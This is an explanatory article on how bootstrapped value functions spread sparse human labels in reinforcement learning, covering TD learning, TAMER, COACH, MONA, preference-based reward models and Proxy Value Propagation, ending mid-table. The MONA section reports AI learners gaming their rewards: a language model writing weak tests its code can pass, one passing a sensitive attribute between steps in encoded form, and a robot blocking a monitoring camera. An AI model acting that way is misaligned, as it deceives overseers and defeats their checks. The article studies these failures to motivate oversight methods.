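# How bootstrapped value functions extend sparse human judgments to unseen situations

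## Rewards, values and learning a guess from a guess

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Much of it relies on value functions, which estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. The rewards often come from people, who might mark a robot's attempt as a success or score a chatbot's answer. People have time to judge only a small fraction of what such systems do. A value function can fill in the rest through bootstrapping, which adjusts the estimate for one situation using the estimate for the situation that came after it. Most estimates in a trained value function can therefore come from its other estimates, many steps removed from any human judgment.

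### A corridor with one approval

A robot moves along a corridor with five positions, numbered 1 to 5, and a charging dock just past position 5. The robot's position is the *state*. At each step the robot takes an *action*, a move left or right. The *policy* is the rule that determines the action in each state. A policy can be random, in which case it gives the probability of each action, but here the policy is always to go right. An *episode* is one run from start to dock.

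A person watched one episode and approved only the last step, from position 5 into the dock. The learner receives a number, called a *reward*, for each step, and the programmer set it to 1 for the approved step. Nobody judged the other four steps. The programmer chose to give each a reward of 0, although the person never called them worthless.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

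G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the returns from position 5 back to position 1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. The discount can be interpreted as a 10% chance, at every step, that the episode ends before anything else happens.

In this corridor the same thing happens every time, but usually outcomes vary, so value is defined as an average. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value V(s) of a state under a policy as the expected discounted sum of rewards for a learner that starts in s and follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same except that the first action is a, whatever the policy would have picked. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, so any learned value above that bound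 is wrong.

Values at neighboring states constrain each other. The *Bellman equation* expresses the constraint, with s′ for the next state:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Under this equation, the value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows. The end of an episode has value 0. For position 3 the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as it should. For a fixed policy and γ below 1, only one set of values satisfies the equation in every state. So a single approval, together with the zeros and the requirement that neighboring values satisfy the equation, determines all five numbers.

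### Two ways to learn the values

A learner doesn't start with the values, and normally it doesn't know the probabilities in the Bellman equation either. It has recorded steps. Two simple rules turn those steps into estimates:

Monte Carlo: V(s) ← V(s) + α [ G − V(s) ]

TD(0): V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Both rules move the old estimate a fraction α (the step size) of the way towards a target. In *Monte Carlo learning*, the target is the return that actually followed. In *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, it is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The bracketed term in the TD rule is the *TD error*. Because V(s′) is itself an estimate, the TD rule updates one guess using another.

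A textbook chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrates the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference (TD) learning with a drive home. A driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is behind a slow truck and expects to need another 10. The trip from the highway exit takes 23 minutes. Monte Carlo learning can correct the estimate made at the exit only once the driver is home, and changes it by a fraction of 23 − 15 = 8 minutes. TD learning can correct it while the driver is still behind the truck, by a fraction of 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes. The TD correction comes sooner but is too small, because the estimate made behind the truck was 3 minutes short.

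The corridor shows the same trade-off. All values start at 0, α is 1, and the learner goes through the one recorded episode repeatedly, from position 1 to the dock.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, pass 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| TD(0), pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TD(0), pass 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| TD(0), pass 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
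| TD(0), pass 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| TD(0), pass 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Monte Carlo learning spreads the approval to every position in the corridor in one pass. TD(0) moves it back only one position per pass, because V(5) is still 0 when the robot first leaves position 4. Replaying the five steps from last to first would also take one pass, so the slowness comes from the order of the updates. In the first pass, four of the five TD updates train a value towards the zero the programmer initially set, and only the update at position 5 uses a human judgment.

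With a smaller step size, the label's first effect on each position is also weaker. At α = 0.5, the first TD pass sets the value of position 5 to 0.5, and the second sets the value of position 4 to 0.225, a quarter of the correct value.

Sutton, who set out TD methods in general form in 1988, called Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program the earliest well-known use of the idea. For each pair of successive positions, the program used the difference between its two evaluations to adjust the earlier one. Sutton argued that TD methods make better use of experience than methods that learn only from final outcomes. The table above seems to show otherwise, but the advantage appears when there is more than one episode and the outcomes vary.

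### The dial between them

Nothing forces a choice between one step and the whole episode. An *n-step target* uses n real rewards and then an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 2, the approval moves back two positions per pass and fills the corridor in three passes. With n = 5, the target reaches the dock from every position, so the rule is equivalent to Monte Carlo learning.

The parameter *λ* (lambda), also between 0 and 1, blends all these targets. It gives the n-step target a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ and the complete return the remaining weight. Setting λ = 0 uses only the one-step target, which is TD(0), and setting λ = 1 uses only the complete return. For values in between, the first pass through the corridor gives each position a value of (γλ)ᵏ, where k is its distance from position 5. With λ = 0.5, the values are 1, 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04, so the label reaches the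 far end on the first pass, but with a sixteenth of the value it would have at λ = 1. Programs usually produce this blend, exactly or approximately, by keeping a fading record of recently visited states, called an *eligibility trace*, and correcting the values of all those states at each step.

The best λ depends on whether random variation or error in the value estimates does more harm. A complete return contains only rewards that the learner received, so it is right on average, but it varies with every chance event in a long episode. A one-step target varies with the chance events of only one step, but it includes any error in V(s′). Intermediate settings often do best, and they beat both extremes on a standard textbook test, a random walk over 19 states. When the rewards are human labels, λ also determines how much of each target comes directly from human judgment and how much from the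 learner's current estimates.

### Why anyone would bootstrap

A person has to watch a robot to judge it, but the robot can log its movements all night unattended. A method that can learn from the unwatched hours is worth having even if it learns more slowly from each episode.

TD learning can use those hours because it can join pieces of different episodes. Suppose one recording starts at position 1 and stops at position 3 because an operator needed the robot elsewhere. Another starts at position 3 and ends in the dock, with the approval. Monte Carlo learning gets nothing for positions 1 and 2, because neither recording contains a complete return from them. TD learning takes V(3) = 0.81 from the second recording, then uses the steps in the first to get 0.729 for position 2 and 0.656 for position 1. The person never judged a run from position 1 to the dock, because none was recorded.

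Bootstrapping joins experience from separate episodes, which works only as well as the *Markov property* holds, meaning that what happens after a state depends on that state and not on how the learner got there. In a standard example, a learner has seen eight short episodes, without discounting. One went from state A to state B and ended with a return of 0. The other seven started in B, and six of them ended with 1 and one with 0, so B is worth 6/8, or 0.75. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 0, the only return seen from A. TD learning, run over these episodes until it settles, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75. The Monte Carlo value fits the recorded episodes perfectly, but the TD value will predict new episodes better if the Markov property holds.

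The Markov property can fail with human labels. Someone who approves of docking may not approve if the robot scraped the wall at position 2 on the way. If the state records only the position, then by position 3 it no longer shows whether the robot scraped the wall, so bootstrapping passes the approval back to careful and careless runs alike.

Where the assumption does hold, TD can need far less data than Monte Carlo. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) compares Monte Carlo estimates with least-squares TD, a variant that solves the Bellman equation directly from counts of observed steps. One of its test problems is a long row of states, like the corridor, in which the dynamics pull the process back towards the middle. The time it takes to escape from the middle to either end grows exponentially with the number of states,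 and a Monte Carlo estimate requires complete escapes. TD needs only steps between neighboring states, which have a probability of at least about 13% however long the row is. For problems of this kind, Cheng and Weare proved that TD can keep its relative error fixed with a number of observed steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

Cheng and Weare's theorem covers finite problems with a separate estimate for every state. It concerns rare events with a reward that the application specifies in advance, which is a somewhat different problem from a shortage of people to supply labels. The same mechanism applies to both, since common steps connect distant states to a rare signal, but the exact rates may differ. Cheng and Weare also note that there is still no comprehensive theory of when TD beats Monte Carlo, despite decades of practical experience in TD's favor.

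### Networks, borrowed data and critics

A corridor fits in a table with one number per state. Camera images don't, so practical systems use *function approximation*: a neural network with adjustable weights w computes V(s) from a description of the state. The update then changes the weights,

w ← w + α [ target − V(s) ] ∇V(s)

where the gradient ∇V(s) is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at s fastest. All states share the weights, so a correction at one state shifts the estimates at others, including states the learner has never met. With a bootstrapped target the correction moves the target too, and the rule ignores that.

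*On-policy learning* estimates the value of a policy from data that the same policy produced, as when the robot that always goes right supplies the data for valuing that behavior. *Off-policy learning* uses data from a different policy, such as recordings of a robot that wandered at random. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the extreme case, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try anything out.

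The best-known off-policy method, Q-learning, trains Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. When a program knows the rewards and probabilities and updates a complete table exactly, each full sweep multiplies the table's worst error by at most γ, a standard result given by Chi and colleagues. At γ = 0.9, about 22 sweeps are enough to cut that error to a tenth. This guarantee does not extend to networks in general, and combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data (the "deadly triad") can make estimates grow without limit.

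Many systems split the work between two networks. The *actor* holds the policy and chooses actions, while the *critic* holds the value function. Training uses the critic to estimate the *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. For the robot that always goes right, a left move at position 3 leads to position 2 and is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. V(3) is 0.81, so the advantage of going left is about −0.154. Going right has an advantage of exactly 0, since the policy already does that. In practice, the TD error after a step often serves as the estimate of the advantage, and training makes the action more likely if the error is positive. On the first four steps of the corridor the reward is 0, so the actor's training signal there comes entirely from the critic's estimates.

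### Unlabeled is not unvisited

The value of 0.656 for a left move came from knowing the corridor's layout. The recorded episode contains no left moves, so replaying it could not have produced that number, however many times it was repeated.

Positions 1 to 4 are *unlabeled states*. They occur in the data and no person has judged them, but recorded steps connect them to the step that somebody did judge. Bootstrapping estimates their values by passing the label back along those steps. A left move at position 3 is an *unvisited action*, and a storeroom off the corridor that the robot never entered is an *unvisited state*. No recorded step takes that action or starts in that state, so no update targets their values. In a table, those values stay at their starting numbers, while in a network they depend on the shared weights and may be sensible or wildly wrong.

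The two also differ in whether the dataset can reveal an error. If V(2) is wrong while V(3) is right, the recorded step from 2 to 3 produces a TD error, which further training shrinks. But if the network's value for the storeroom is wrong, the dataset contains nothing to check it against.

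## What a human label is taken to mean

In the corridor example, the programmer turned one approval into a reward of 1, and every value depended on that choice. But the person only pressed a button marked "good". They might have liked the last step for its own sake, judged it the right move because of where it led, or noticed that it was better than what the robot usually did. These are judgments of different quantities, and some of those quantities should not be summed over time.

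Write h for the label a person gives to action a in state s. Algorithms treat it in four main ways:

| Reading | Assumption about the label | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | h = r(s, a) | Sums labels over time: Q(s, a) = E[h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …] |
| Value | h = Q*(s, a) | Takes the action with the highest predicted label |
| Advantage | h = Q(s, a) − V(s) under the current policy | Makes the action more or less likely, in proportion to h |
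| Training data | h is a sample of what people would say | Fits a model r̂(s, a), then uses its output as the reward at every step |

Q* is the value of an action if the learner acts as well as possible afterwards. The last row overlaps with the others because a programmer who fits a model to the labels must still decide what the model's output means.

### TAMER and the trainer's foresight

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, uses the value reading. A person watches the learner and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad, worth +1 and −1. The program fits a model ĥ(s, a) of these labels by shrinking the error

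δ = h − ĥ(s, a)

and the learner always takes the action with the highest prediction. People react late, so TAMER divides each key press among recent actions. One version credits whatever the learner was doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier.

For action values, the TD error is r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, show that if γ is 0, the middle term vanishes and the rest is TAMER's error in different notation. TAMER is therefore reinforcement learning with no bootstrapping. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, justify this by explaining that the trainer has already considered the long run. Someone who approves a move to the right at position 2 does so because the dock is to the right, so adding the later approvals would count the dock twice.

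This means TAMER cannot pass a label back along recorded steps. If ĥ is a table and the only label is the single approval from the corridor, moving right scores 1 at position 5, but both moves score 0 at positions 1 to 4, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them there. A label affects the scores in an unlabeled state only if the model generalizes to that state, so the trainer has to teach the route more or less step by step.

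### Summing the labels, and why the robot may never finish

VI-TAMER keeps TAMER's model of the labels but treats its output as a reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, combined it with value iteration (the "VI"), which sweeps repeatedly over all the states with the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [ ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where P is the probability of each next state, which the program has to know. With γ = 0 the learner acts exactly as under TAMER. With γ = 0.99, a label affects the values of states dozens of steps earlier.

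Knox and Stone wanted to know which discount factor γ suits human labels. They had noticed that researchers who trained on human reward mostly used values from 0.7 to 0.9, whereas in the rest of reinforcement learning γ is rarely below 0.9. One group used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to about 0.13 of its original value.

Their explanation starts with the observation that trainers tend to give more positive reward than negative. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or a driving task, 45 did this, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

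Suppose the robot is at position 5. Docking earns +1 and ends the episode. The trainer also gives +0.1 for any step that looks reasonable, including steps back and forth between positions 4 and 5. At γ = 0.99, the two options are worth:

- docking now: 1
- shuttling forever: 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

So a learner that maximizes the sum never docks. Shuttling for a while and then docking earns less than continuing to shuttle, since it gives up the rest of the loop for a single +1. To change this, the trainer would have to make docking worth more than 10, and at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. At γ = 0 the comparison is 1 against 0.1, and the robot docks. The better choice switches at γ = 0.9, where the loop is worth exactly 1.

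Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the *positive circuits* problem. A positive circuit is any repeatable loop whose labels add up to more than zero. To see how common the problem was, they took 19 models of human reward from people who had taught a simulated car to rock between two hills until it reached the top of one. They then trained a new agent on each model at a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet with every model, the agent trained at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the one trained at γ = 0.

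Those trainers had been teaching a learner with γ = 0 and may have adjusted their labels to suit it. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained VI-TAMER live in a small grid world, each at one of five discount factors. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained at least one positive circuit. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers ended up giving more punishment than praise, the opposite of what people do by default.

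Knox and Stone's remedy was to make the task *continuing*, so that reaching the goal sends the learner back to the start and values include the reward expected after the restart. If docking returns the robot to position 1, repeated trips to the dock are worth about 28 from position 5 at γ = 0.99, while the loop is still worth 10. VI-TAMER trained this way did about equally well at every γ below 1.

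Summing was useful at high discount factors. Of 19 successful learners trained at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten tested squares off the usual path, some of which they may never have visited in training. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found another way. No learner trained below γ = 0.9 did. The learners that found another way had learned from the labels where the goal was, as well as a list of moves. Unlike most learners, VI-TAMER knew the layout of the grid, which helped because it could pass values through squares it had never entered.

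It also depended on sweeping all 30 squares about 40 times per step. In a variant that mostly updated states near the learner, as most practical algorithms do, the learner took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 with full sweeps. Knox and Stone again suspected that generous praise was the cause. All values started at 0, so praise raised the values of squares the learner had already visited, while distant squares, including the goal, stayed at 0. They recommended γ = 0 for applications at the time and high γ for research.

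### COACH and labels that depend on the learner

TAMER and VI-TAMER both treat a label as depending only on the state and the action, not on how the learner has been behaving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people label that way. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route without stepping on green ones, and rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog actually followed a script, and in the third and last episode it always took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

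The dog's behavior differed only in the first two episodes, but people's labels for the same later step depended on whether the dog was improving. They gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour all along, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the shortest route.

Earlier evidence was more ambiguous. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that several TAMER studies had found that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. That could mean that trainers stop praising what the learner already does well, or just that they get tired, though fatigue doesn't explain feedback changing sign.

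The advantage behaves in the way these trainers did. When an action improves on the current policy, its advantage shrinks towards 0 as the policy adopts it and turns negative once the policy has found something better. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this reading. Its update is

θ ← θ + α h ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action under the policy and θ stands for the policy's weights. The person's label h takes the place of the critic's TD error, so there is no learned value function and nothing to bootstrap. An eligibility trace lets a label affect earlier actions too. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train five behaviors on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera features.

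Advantage labels work poorly as rewards to be summed. By definition, the advantages of a policy's own actions average to zero in every state, so a value function trained on accurate, current advantage labels would be 0 everywhere, even if some states were far better than others. Stored labels also go out of date. The praise for the dog's detour no longer applies once the dog knows the shortest route, but a learner that replays old labels as fixed rewards would keep being rewarded for the detour.

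### Feedback of one kind, an algorithm for another

According to Karalus and Lindner, it is still an open question which reading fits people best. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the algorithm's designer guesses the wrong reading. It defines three idealized trainers. One gives the task's one-step reward, another gives 1 when the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise, and the third gives the advantage.

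TAMER learns a bad policy from one-step rewards because they leave out an action's future consequences. It always chooses the action with the largest immediate label, on the assumption that the label already includes those consequences. The corridor with a single approval is a small example, and Shah and colleagues saw the same failure in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. TAMER does fine with the trainer who marks each action right or wrong.

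COACH converges with one-step rewards, but it behaves as if the discount factor γ were always 1. Shah and colleagues give an example in which going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH still goes left. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges for all three trainers if the feedback is consistent, though the resulting policy may be only locally best.

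They also argue that Q-learning, which sums its labels, recovers the intended policy from right-or-wrong marks, because every wrong action removes a term from 1 + γ + γ² + …. That holds if correct behavior can keep earning 1 forever, but in the corridor, docking ends the episode. Suppose each move to the right earns 1 and each move to the left earns 0, with γ = 0.9. Docking from position 5 earns 1, while repeatedly stepping left and coming back is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. Q-learning therefore prefers the loop, even though half its moves are wrong. A trainer who gave −1 for left moves would prevent this, because each round trip would then add up to slightly less than zero after discounting.

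### Making foresight the overseer's job

TAMER relies on trainers happening to look ahead. A designer can instead ask them to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a safety measure for AI systems whose long plans people may not be able to follow. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each action by how useful it is likely to prove later on, and the training signal for that action is

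r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

with nothing added from later steps. Without the usual discounted value of the next state, an action gets no credit for making a later reward possible unless the overseer approved of it beforehand. Training then can't reinforce a plan in which an innocent-looking first step sets up cheating in the second. For this to work, the approval has to rest on a prediction. If the overseer waited to see the outcome and scored the action by that, the later reward would find its way back to the earlier step after all.

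Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests and then code, and was rewarded if the code passed its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while the code got worse. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests on their merits, so the model had nothing to gain from weak ones, and its code was more often correct. In the second, a language model handled loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training taught it to pass a sensitive attribute from the first step to the second in encoded form, but MONA did not. In the third, a robot in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary learner blocked the camera and pushed in more boxes, while the MONA learner pushed in only one.

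In these experiments, MONA used no information that ordinary training lacked, and nobody needed to detect the cheating. An agent can still cheat within a single step by exploiting the immediate reward.

The main drawback is that the overseer's foresight limits the learner. If the corridor has a shortcut the overseer doesn't know about, and the first step towards it looks like a mistake, MONA trains the robot not to take that step. A learner that sums rewards could find the shortcut by reaching the dock by chance. Knox and Stone's blocked-path test shows the same trade-off, since only learners trained at a γ of 0.9 or higher found a new route. The limit matters little in tasks where the overseer can recognize a good step without being able to think of it.

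### A model that labels everything

The reward-model route returns to summing, but automates the labeler. Its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, of a learner playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward model r̂ so that

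P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the steps of each clip. The learner trained on r̂ as its reward at every step, while new comparisons kept arriving and the model kept changing. People judged less than 1% of the learner's experience. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

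If two clips are equally long, adding the same constant to r̂ at every step changes both sums by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. Human comparisons therefore can't determine whether an ordinary step is worth +0.1 or −0.1. This matters a good deal for the positive circuits problem, because that difference decided whether the robot docked or shuttled. Christiano and colleagues avoided the question in the Atari games by hiding the ends of episodes from the learner, so that play became one continuous run. They did this because the end of a game could itself reveal the task, but the change is much the same as the one Knox and Stone made.

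*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the approach spread to language models, image generation and robotics, and how the feedback expanded from comparisons to include ratings, corrections and written comments. According to the survey, training the reward model separately from the policy makes the first step ordinary supervised learning and lets developers test the model before any policy trains on it. The learner can also practice on episodes that nobody judged, using the model's scores. The survey also covers methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the preferences. Hardly anyone used these for a long time, until interest revived with the fine-tuning of language models.

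Some language model developers start the critic, which estimates values, from a copy of the reward model. *Proxy value propagation* uses no reward model and spreads a person's corrections directly through TD updates.

In the corridor, a reward model would replace the programmer's four zeros with four predictions of what the person would have said. If the predictions are good, they give the value function far more information about the person's judgment than one approval does. If the model wrongly predicts approval for the step from 2 to 3, bootstrapping passes the mistake back to position 1 just as it would a real approval. The TD errors won't show the mistake, because they measure only whether the values agree with the rewards the model supplied.

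## How labels travel through recorded experience

When every state has its own table entry, one formula gives the effect of every label on every value. List the values of all the states as V, and the expected reward for the next step from each state as r. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy that produced the data. The Bellman equation for all states at once is

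V = r + γPV

Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The inverse of I − γP exists whenever γ is below 1, and it equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …. The entry of Pᵏ in row s and column s′ is the probability that a robot starting in s is in s′ exactly k steps later. So the same entry of the sum is the expected number of visits to s′, with a visit k steps ahead counting as γᵏ. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces this matrix, the *successor representation*, to work by Dayan in 1993 and to the older theory of Markov chains.

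For the corridor, with a robot that always goes right, the matrix is:

| Starting from | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 | Visits to 4 | Visits to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Position 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Position 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the weight of each label in one state's value. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) points out that each column is the value function for a reward of 1 at a single state. The last column therefore contains the five values that TD learning took five passes to find.

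If a state is certain to lead to a label in k steps, the label has a weight of γᵏ in that state's value. At γ = 0.9 the weight falls to a tenth after 22 steps, and at γ = 0.99 after about 229. The weight is lower if the label might not be reached. For example, if an operator diverted the robot from position 3 into a side passage in a quarter of the recorded runs, and nobody approved anything there, the approval at position 5 would have a weight of 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.61, at position 3. If no chain of recorded steps leads from a state to a label, the label has no effect on that state's value.

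When P is unknown, a learner can use counts of recorded steps instead, as least-squares TD does. TD(0) with a table, replayed over the same data until its values settle, reaches the same values without building the matrix. The order in which it learns them also follows the corridor pattern. In *StructRL*, Nowak (2026) trained a learner on a 10-by-10 grid and recorded when the predicted spread of returns at each square grew fastest. This mostly happened early for squares near the goal and late for distant ones. Updating squares in this order sped up learning, but Nowak's method had to simulate where each action would lead, which many learners can't do.

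### What a labeling mistake costs

The matrix also shows how far wrong labels can push the values. Suppose every reward is off by at most ε. The error in V is the matrix times the error in r, and since no row of the matrix adds up to more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), no value can be off by more than

ε / (1 − γ)

This limit on the error is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. The error reaches it when the task never ends and every mistake has the same sign, as when a labeler rates everything slightly too high. If the mistakes are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, most of them cancel. Along a path that never revisits a state, the error in the value then has a standard deviation of at most σ/√(1 − γ²), or about 7σ at γ = 0.99. A small consistent bias can therefore cause more error in the value than much larger random mistakes.

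The bias's effect on behavior depends on whether episodes end. In a task that never ends, an extra 0.05 on every step raises all values equally and changes no decision. In the corridor, where episodes end, it adds 0.05 to the value of position 5 and 0.205 to the value of position 1, because more steps remain from position 1. This makes longer routes look better than they should. Generous praise kept the robot from docking in the positive circuits problem in the same way.

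A wrong label at position 5 affects all five values, so it matters more than one at position 1, which affects only its own. If people can check only a few labels, the best ones to check are at states that many recorded paths pass through.

### Labels held fixed

A programmer can also treat a label as the state's value. The learner then fixes each labeled state's value at its label and sets every other state's value to the average value of the states that follow it. A similar method works for data with no time order, such as scanned digits of which people have labeled a few. In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003), Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty connected similar images in a graph, fixed the labeled ones at 0 or 1, and gave every other image the weighted average of its neighbors' values.

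The solution can be understood through a random walk that starts at an unlabeled image and keeps moving to a neighbor, favoring similar ones, until it reaches a labeled image. The starting image's value is the probability that the label reached is 1. *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (2024) explains that, more generally, each label is weighted by the probability that the walk reaches it first. This works well when the data form separate clusters and labels aren't too rare, because the walk then usually reaches a label before it enters the wrong cluster.

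The links in Zhu and colleagues' graph work equally in both directions, while TD learning passes values only from later states to earlier ones. TD learning also discounts values at each step, whereas the graph's averages don't fade with distance. Suppose the only label in the corridor is a 1 at position 3. Averaging over neighbors gives all five positions a value of 1. TD learning with a reward of 1 there gives 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0 and 0, since no reward comes after position 3.

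*Semi-supervised learning with max-margin graph cuts* (2026) adds fading to the graph method by giving the random walk a chance of falling into a sink at every step, so confidence drops as the number of links from a labeled point grows. Discounting can be interpreted the same way, as a chance that the episode ends at each step.

Both methods depend on the links being right. When Zhu and colleagues tried to separate handwritten ones from twos by comparing pixels, their basic rule classified most of the images as ones. The ranking of the images was still useful, and accuracy improved considerably once they corrected for the expected share of each digit. TD learning doesn't require anyone to choose a measure of similarity, because its links are steps that actually happened. Holding a label fixed also assumes that the person who gave it was right. For doubtful labels, Zhu and colleagues suggested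 moving the label to an extra node attached to the image, so that evidence from the image's neighbors could override it.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, combined fixed labels with TD learning in a method for training simulated cars, known as PVP. A person watches the car drive and can take over at any moment by holding a button. During a takeover the program records both the person's action a_h, which the car carries out, and the action a_n that the agent wanted to take. It trains the critic to minimize

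E_takeovers[ (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)² ] + E_all steps[ (Q(s, a) − γ max Q̄(s′, a′))² ]

The first part pulls the value of the human action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. The second part is the ordinary TD error without the reward, applied to every recorded step, including those where the person watched without intervening. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the targets steadier. The actor learns to choose the actions with the highest Q.

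Without rewards, r is 0 everywhere, so the matrix solution gives every state a value of 0. In the exact case, any nonzero value must therefore come from a takeover. Peng and colleagues call the results "proxy values" because they don't estimate any return. Expanding the squares in the first part gives the loss of conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the values of doubtful actions, plus a penalty that keeps the values small.

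PVP stores takeovers and unsupervised driving in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so random sampling from a single buffer would mostly miss them. Before Peng and colleagues sampled equally from both buffers, the car sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an episode, even though the person had shown it how several times, because each demonstration was brief.

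### How well it worked

The main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 50 road layouts for training and another 50 for testing. Using a keyboard, the person drove for about 14,600 of the 40,000 training steps, or about 24 minutes at ten steps per second. The agent then completed 85.7% of its test drives alone. An agent trained without the TD part of the loss completed 22.0%, even though the person had driven for a similar number of steps (13,500). Both agents learned from takeovers, but without TD, the critic's values everywhere else came only from the network's generalization.

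Imitation methods needed more human driving than PVP and did worse. HG-DAgger, which copies only what the person does during takeovers, reached a 4.5% success rate with 39,000 human steps, and a method that gives takeovers extra weight reached 46.5% with 35,800. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm underlying Peng and colleagues' driving version of PVP, reached 70% after a million steps using the simulator's own reward. Adding that reward to PVP lowered its success rate to 75.5%.

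Peng and colleagues removed or changed other parts of the method in CARLA, another driving simulator, using 24,000 steps and an overhead image of the road:

| Version | Human steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 0.73 |
| Without balanced buffers | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| Without the agent's own driving | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| With the simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 0.47 |
| With conservative Q-learning's loss | 8,000 | 0.27 |
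| With a randomized policy | 12,300 | 0.20 |

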